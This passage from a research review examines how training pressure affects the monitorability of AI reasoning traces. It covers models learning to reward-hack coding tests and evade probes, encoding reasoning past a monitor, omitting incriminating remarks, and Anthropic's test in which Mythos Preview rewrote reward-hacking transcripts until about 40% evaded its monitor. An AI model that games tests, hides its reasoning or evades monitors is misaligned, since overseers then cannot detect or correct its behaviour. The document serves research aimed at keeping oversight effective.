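| MMLU-Pro | 100 steps of compression | 115 | 3.910 | 76.7% |
| | 200 steps, then repair | 119 | 3.908 | 76.7% |
| AIME | 100 steps of compression | 1,583 | 3.734 | 60.8% |
| | 200 steps, then repair | 1,637 | 3.685 | 64.2% |

The repaired model was slightly ahead on GPQA-Diamond, level on MMLU-Pro and slightly behind on AIME. Its advantage on GPQA-Diamond was larger for the worst of four traces per question (3.444 against 3.335), as expected from a method that concentrates on the least informative traces. Its AIME accuracy was higher, but still far below what it was before compression. Most of the recovered score seems to come with the extra length.

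Added length is a drawback for models with uncompressed traces too. On a set of ethical dilemmas, 50 steps of training with the information reward roughly doubled the length of GPT-OSS-20B's traces. After 100 steps, they were more than three times their original length. After seeing this growth, the researchers chose to report results for the model from step 50.

### Copying the output into the trace

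The simplest way to make an output predictable is to write it in the trace. Such a copy gives no extra information to a monitor that also sees the output. Anwar and colleagues looked for copying in the models from the three original tasks. The complete output never appeared word for word in the Python traces. On BigMath it appeared in 76% of traces, compared with 84% for models trained on the correct reward. Both rates are high because a derivation normally ends with its answer.

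On Lean 4, copying rose from zero to 53%. The researchers think these copies were drafts, partly because the model sometimes revised them. When the researchers deleted the copied passages from the traces, the monitor's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any task.

Describing the reward in the prompt might change a model's behavior. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it that the grader rewarded predictable answers. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. With a different prompt that explained the formula and how to exploit it, the share was 26%. In one trace, the model wrote that a matching answer "yields high MI", meaning mutual information.

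A judge model found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference in the information score. Repeating an answer earns little reward if the other traces in the group lead to the same answer. But the score was 26% higher with the prompt that mentioned predictability than with the ordinary one, so repeating answers may have been slightly rewarded.

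### Private codes

A private code is harder to rule out, because the score uses the model's own probabilities. A code that the model can decode but the monitor can't would earn the full information reward.

The researchers set up a task in which such a code would be the best strategy. A three-billion-parameter model had to solve simple equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the information reward, it left out steps and solved about 60% of the equations. The researchers added the information reward in five runs. One model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and solved nearly all the equations with a readable trace. Three left out fewer steps but sometimes wrote false ones, which they ignored when giving the answer. The fifth wrote heavily encoded text. It had the highest information score and got past the monitor, but it failed to solve most of the equations.

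In the fifth run, the monitor was instructed to overlook missing steps, so leaving steps out no longer worked. The reward against omission and the stricter monitor together pushed the model towards encoding. The model's failure at the equations suggests that small models can't yet reason well in a code, though that may change.

Calculating the score with the monitor's probabilities would remove the reward for a code the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it. The χ² limit should also discourage new codes, though the equation experiments didn't use it. If a model already has a private code before the extra training, the limit will tend to preserve that code along with every other meaning.

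A model might also learn to write informative traces in general but still be able to conceal something when it matters. In the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues say that a training objective can't rule this out. They argue that leaving the monitor out of training helps, because the model then has no particular monitor to learn to evade. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful change in how well the compressed model followed instructions about its trace.

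The two papers share their lead authors, Usman Anwar and Tim Bakker, so neither is an independent check on the other. The researchers note that the repair experiments used deliberately degraded models. They have not yet shown that the gains extend to failures that arise in ordinary training, or that the gains persist through further training.

### Motives and constant habits

A trace can predict the output perfectly and still leave out the motive. If the model that favours one supplier praises that supplier's delivery times in its trace, the praise already makes the recommendation predictable, so admitting the favouritism would add almost nothing to the score. The theory covers only properties of the output, and Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it applies when a monitor is looking for a property of the model itself.

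The reward also does less to encourage a model to disclose misbehaviour when that misbehaviour is more consistent. In Yan and Hewitt's length task, the models trained on the wrong reward exceeded the word limit in every attempt. Anyone who knew how the models behaved could have predicted this from the prompt, so a trace that mentioned it would score no higher. The model would get more reward by describing what differs between attempts, such as the topics it plans to cover.

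## Small doses of direct grading

A reward for predictive traces applies steady pressure to them without a grader judging their content. A developer could instead let an ordinary grader read the traces but limit its influence, by giving its verdict little weight, grading only a few traces, or penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. How much direct grading traces can undergo and remain monitorable is a practical question, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded traces by accident.

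### Rewards that depend on a monitor

*Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) studies how training incentives affect monitorability. Anwar and colleagues report that directly rewarding a model for making a monitor accurate brought only limited and inconsistent gains. Adversarial incentives, which set the model against the monitor, reduced monitorability. According to Zhou and Tao, the reduction remained after MacDermott and colleagues controlled for task accuracy, so a change in the model's ability doesn't fully explain it.

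Anwar and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no feedback gives the model too little guidance on how to change its trace. If the monitor is right about all eight attempts in a group, or wrong about all eight, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the monitor is right about only some, the reward favours those traces but doesn't identify which sentence helped. Concealment may be easier to learn, since leaving out one incriminating sentence can be enough. Developers therefore shouldn't count on a little training for monitorability to offset a little training that encourages concealment.

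### Penalties too weak to stop cheating

Wong and colleagues come closest to studying dose, although their model wrote no reasoning trace. They varied how readily the monitor raised a flag, and the penalty for a flag, from half to twice the reward for a correct program. Light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating. The model learned to cheat despite them, without first learning to evade the monitor.

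The reward explains why. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for compiling, and honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and a flag subtracts 3 points. A cheat then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If a flag subtracts only 1.5 points, the averages are 2.15 for a cheat and 1.4 for an honest attempt. With these numbers, an honest attempt earns more on average only when a flag subtracts more than about 2.4 points.

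When the penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward, fewer runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65), but the models tended more to shift their internal activations away from what a probe recognised (a much weaker correlation of 0.24). Under the strongest setting, the model ended up writing only wrong programs in 40% of runs. Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented cheating without hurting performance.

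Models could also learn to evade a probe while behaving well. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on examples of the exact cheat from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating in new runs too, but the models' activations still shifted about as much as those of models trained against an ordinary probe. A developer might see honest programs and not realise that the probe had become less reliable.

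Giving the trace penalty a small weight may also not keep its effect on training small. Both Wong and colleagues and Zhou and Tao divided each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, a common step in this kind of training. Suppose all eight attempts in a group earn one point for solving the task, and one of them loses 0.01 points for a remark in its trace. After the division, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4. A penalty of half a point would produce the same advantages. When all the attempts in a group score the same on the task, even a tiny trace penalty therefore determines which ones become more likely.

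### The same low score from very different runs

Zhou and Tao's penalty for settling on an answer early shows how little a developer can learn from a falling score. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with it for 120 steps. One version checked the trace at five cut-off points and the other at one. The coefficients were 1.0 on the monitor's penalty and 0.0001 on drift from the starting model.

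Each version had three runs, all with the same model and the same problems in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the weights added for training and the random choices in sampling.

| Penalty | Seed | Median suspicion score | Cheats | Honest successes | Step when cheating took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cut-offs | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | – |
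| Five cut-offs | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 40 |
| Five cut-offs | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 96 |
| One cut-off | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 54 |
| One cut-off | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | – |
| One cut-off | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | – |
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0% | 54 |

Three runs per version are too few to estimate how often cheating takes over, or to say which version is better. They do show that one configuration can produce both outcomes with the same median score. A developer who trains a large model once sees only one outcome and can't tell from the score which it is.

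A fall in flags is evidence that a model has stopped cheating only if the fall would be less likely had the model kept cheating. If a low score is equally likely whether or not the model still cheats, it gives the developer no reason to change their beliefs. Before the model trained against these same scores, they had separated cheating programs from honest ones moderately well.

The size of the penalties wouldn't have helped either. Zhou and Tao penalised an attempt only if it committed to its answer earlier than its group's average, and they rescaled the differences within each group. A group whose attempts all committed at the same point therefore received no penalty, whether that point was early or late. The average penalty stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs.

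Hidden tests distinguished the runs, but a single check can come too soon. In one run, cheating took over only at step 96, so a developer who last ran the hidden tests at step 90 would have missed it. Zhou and Tao don't claim that the three better runs would have stayed better after step 120.

### What a drift penalty can protect

A drift penalty charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a drift coefficient β, training maximises

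average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible policy under this objective gives each attempt y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp[R(y)/β].

Suppose a candid remark lowers the reward by δ and has no other effect on it. Its odds of appearing then fall by a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the odds fall by about 10%. If β is 0.0001, as in Zhou and Tao's runs, they fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ and the remark effectively disappears.

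A β of 0.1 still lets the model learn the task, since an advantage of one point multiplies an attempt's odds by about 22,000. A developer could therefore, in principle, choose a β that is large compared with the trace penalty and small compared with the task reward. But the formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training stops earlier. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also enlarge a small trace penalty before the drift penalty has any effect.

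Zhou and Tao tested only one drift coefficient, 0.0001, which they took from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). In that earlier study, cheating and probe evasion were common at this setting, and honest behaviour appeared when the drift penalty and the detector penalty were both high enough. That combination is not a small dose. The detectors were also probes, so the result may not carry over to graders that read traces.

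Average drift is also a poor warning sign of the loss of rare remarks. If one trace in a thousand mentions a misaligned goal and training removes all such mentions, the divergence can be as low as −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice. A drift penalty preserves the starting model's habits, including any reluctance it learned from earlier models' traces.

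### Anthropic's accidents

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error let reward code see the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The reward code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to score responses. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

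The affected episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. The overall share was 8%, but it could have been much higher in particular environments, where the reward code may have had access to every trace. The 8% figure also doesn't measure how much the reward code's scores depended on the traces.

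Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to keep secrets in its trace. The clearest change came in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. With long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for this one.

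Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes this advantage to what the model leaves out of its reasoning. When allowed to reason at length, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged it. Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task. This is what we would expect if graders had taught the model to leave out incriminating remarks. But the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it can't explain the difference on its own unless they were exposed to it less. Mythos Preview is also much more capable, which could account for some of the difference.

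Other tests were less concerning. Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over long conversations. Anthropic also repeated Roger's paraphrasing experiment with 9,000 of the model's maths traces and found that performance was very similar with the original and paraphrased traces. This makes a private code unlikely in maths, but Anthropic acknowledges that the model may still leave out information a monitor needs.

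Graders could also have influenced the traces in ways other than the error. Some of the fine-tuning data had passed through filters that could read traces. Mythos Preview also learned from the transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of this chain had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning, so grading one model's reasoning may have influenced several generations.

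Anthropic also tested how much feedback a model needs to get past a monitor. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking, which its training monitor reliably detected, so that they would evade detection. After one rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every type of hack still counted as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits over ten rounds, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor. The test measures the model's ability to evade detection when instructed to, and it suggests that a modest amount of detailed feedback can make evasion much more successful.

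Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports at least two other incidents. An earlier error let graders see the reasoning traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training, when those samples may have had more influence. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

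Redwood Research estimates that someone could have found the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. The chance that none of the 100 would come from an affected episode is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If an error affected only 0.01% of episodes, the same audit would miss it about 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 samples. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. Building a fairly reliable process like this might take a couple of person-weeks.

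### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen traces during the training of several released models, despite its policy against putting direct pressure on traces. Redwood, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts, including the trace) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training.

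OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. The monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no change in the score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

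OpenAI also deliberately trained traces in experiments, for example to make them sound more confident. The amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the training of any released model did.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence weighs strongly against a large, obvious effect, and the experiments make it unlikely that the kinds of properties OpenAI tested changed substantially. But a rare kind of remark could disappear from the reasoning traces without affecting the average monitorability score.

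In Redwood's example, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gives lower scores only to those. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goals. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that grading suppressed remarks about power-seeking or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

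Even in that scenario, Redwood expects the trace would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging. A developer would be more likely to lose evidence about the model's aims, which it would want before deciding whether to deploy the model.

The comparison between graders was too coarse to rule out a small effect of seeing the trace. Even graders that couldn't see it disagreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly. If they disagreed 3% of the time, as Redwood supposes, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace could go unnoticed. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to report the average change in score caused by seeing the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

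Redwood's verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company answered Redwood's most important questions before publication, but some claims still rest on evidence it hasn't shared. Redwood says the disclosure wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

### How weak pressure adds up

Redwood wanted to compare the largest effect OpenAI could have missed with the smallest dose known to damage a trace. To do this, it assumes that weak pressure over many trajectories has the same effect as full pressure on proportionally fewer. Let T be the task reward, and let S be a reward for some property of the trace on a comparable scale. If the total reward is

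R = T + εS,

the average contribution of S to the change in the weights over N trajectories is proportional to

N × ε × ∇E[S].

If the trace determines a fraction ε of the reward on N trajectories, its effect on training would be the same as if it determined the whole reward on εN trajectories. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the trace reward would have the same effect over 100 million trajectories as a full-strength one over 10,000. Redwood expects this to hold for a simple policy gradient with small learning steps, and knows of no strong evidence against it.

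The equivalence applies only to the average effect. Task rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to the trace, which pushes the trace's habits in random directions. This random movement grows roughly with √N, while the systematic push from grading grows with εN. The systematic push therefore stands out only when N is well above 1/ε², which is 100 million in this example. With fewer trajectories, a developer may learn little from a single run about the effect of the grading. Dividing by the standard deviation could also make a weak signal stronger than the formula predicts.

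Redwood miscalculates the relevant share of trajectories in its power-seeking example. The share is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 1.5 in 100,000, but the review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The printed figure would be correct for a rate of 1%, which Redwood uses elsewhere in the review to calculate that up to 1.5 billion tokens could be affected, supposing the whole training run might have involved ten trillion. At a rate of 0.1%, the number would be 150 million.

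The correction weakens the argument but doesn't settle it. Redwood thinks even 1.5 in 10,000 of OpenAI's reinforcement learning could exceed the amount used in almost any published study of how fast monitorability declines. One of Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 400 steps of 256 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts in total. If OpenAI's trajectories averaged 1,000 tokens, 150 million tokens would be 150,000 trajectories, more than in that run. If they averaged 50,000 tokens, which they might for long agent tasks, there would be only 3,000. Each trajectory normally receives one overall reward, so the number of trajectories may matter more than the number of tokens. OpenAI hasn't published either figure because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive.

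OpenAI's experiments are a better guide than these estimates, but only for the properties they measured, because different features of a trace probably change at different speeds. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to its main worry, such as whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned aims.

### Why the accidents may matter less than ordinary training

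Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He guesses that this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the traces, though not mainly through the accidental grading. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output, and sometimes reason in the output. Graders that read only outputs would then also judge some of the reasoning, and the models could apply what they learned to their private traces. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes trace-like text in its messages to users, and says this may have made its traces more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets.

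Greenblatt adds that the example traces used to start reasoning training may show models clearly doing some reasoning without writing it down. Both explanations are guesses, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the 8% error. But they fit the evidence on spillover and on traces inherited from earlier models. In its review of OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research says it is very plausible that these two mechanisms matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It warns staff and activists against focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces.

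Greenblatt also expects that training against traces mostly changes what a model writes when it doesn't need to write anything, and does less to help it solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If he is right, a small dose would leave the reasoning for a difficult proof largely intact. It would be most likely to remove remarks the task doesn't require, such as a passing doubt about whether a shortcut is allowed.
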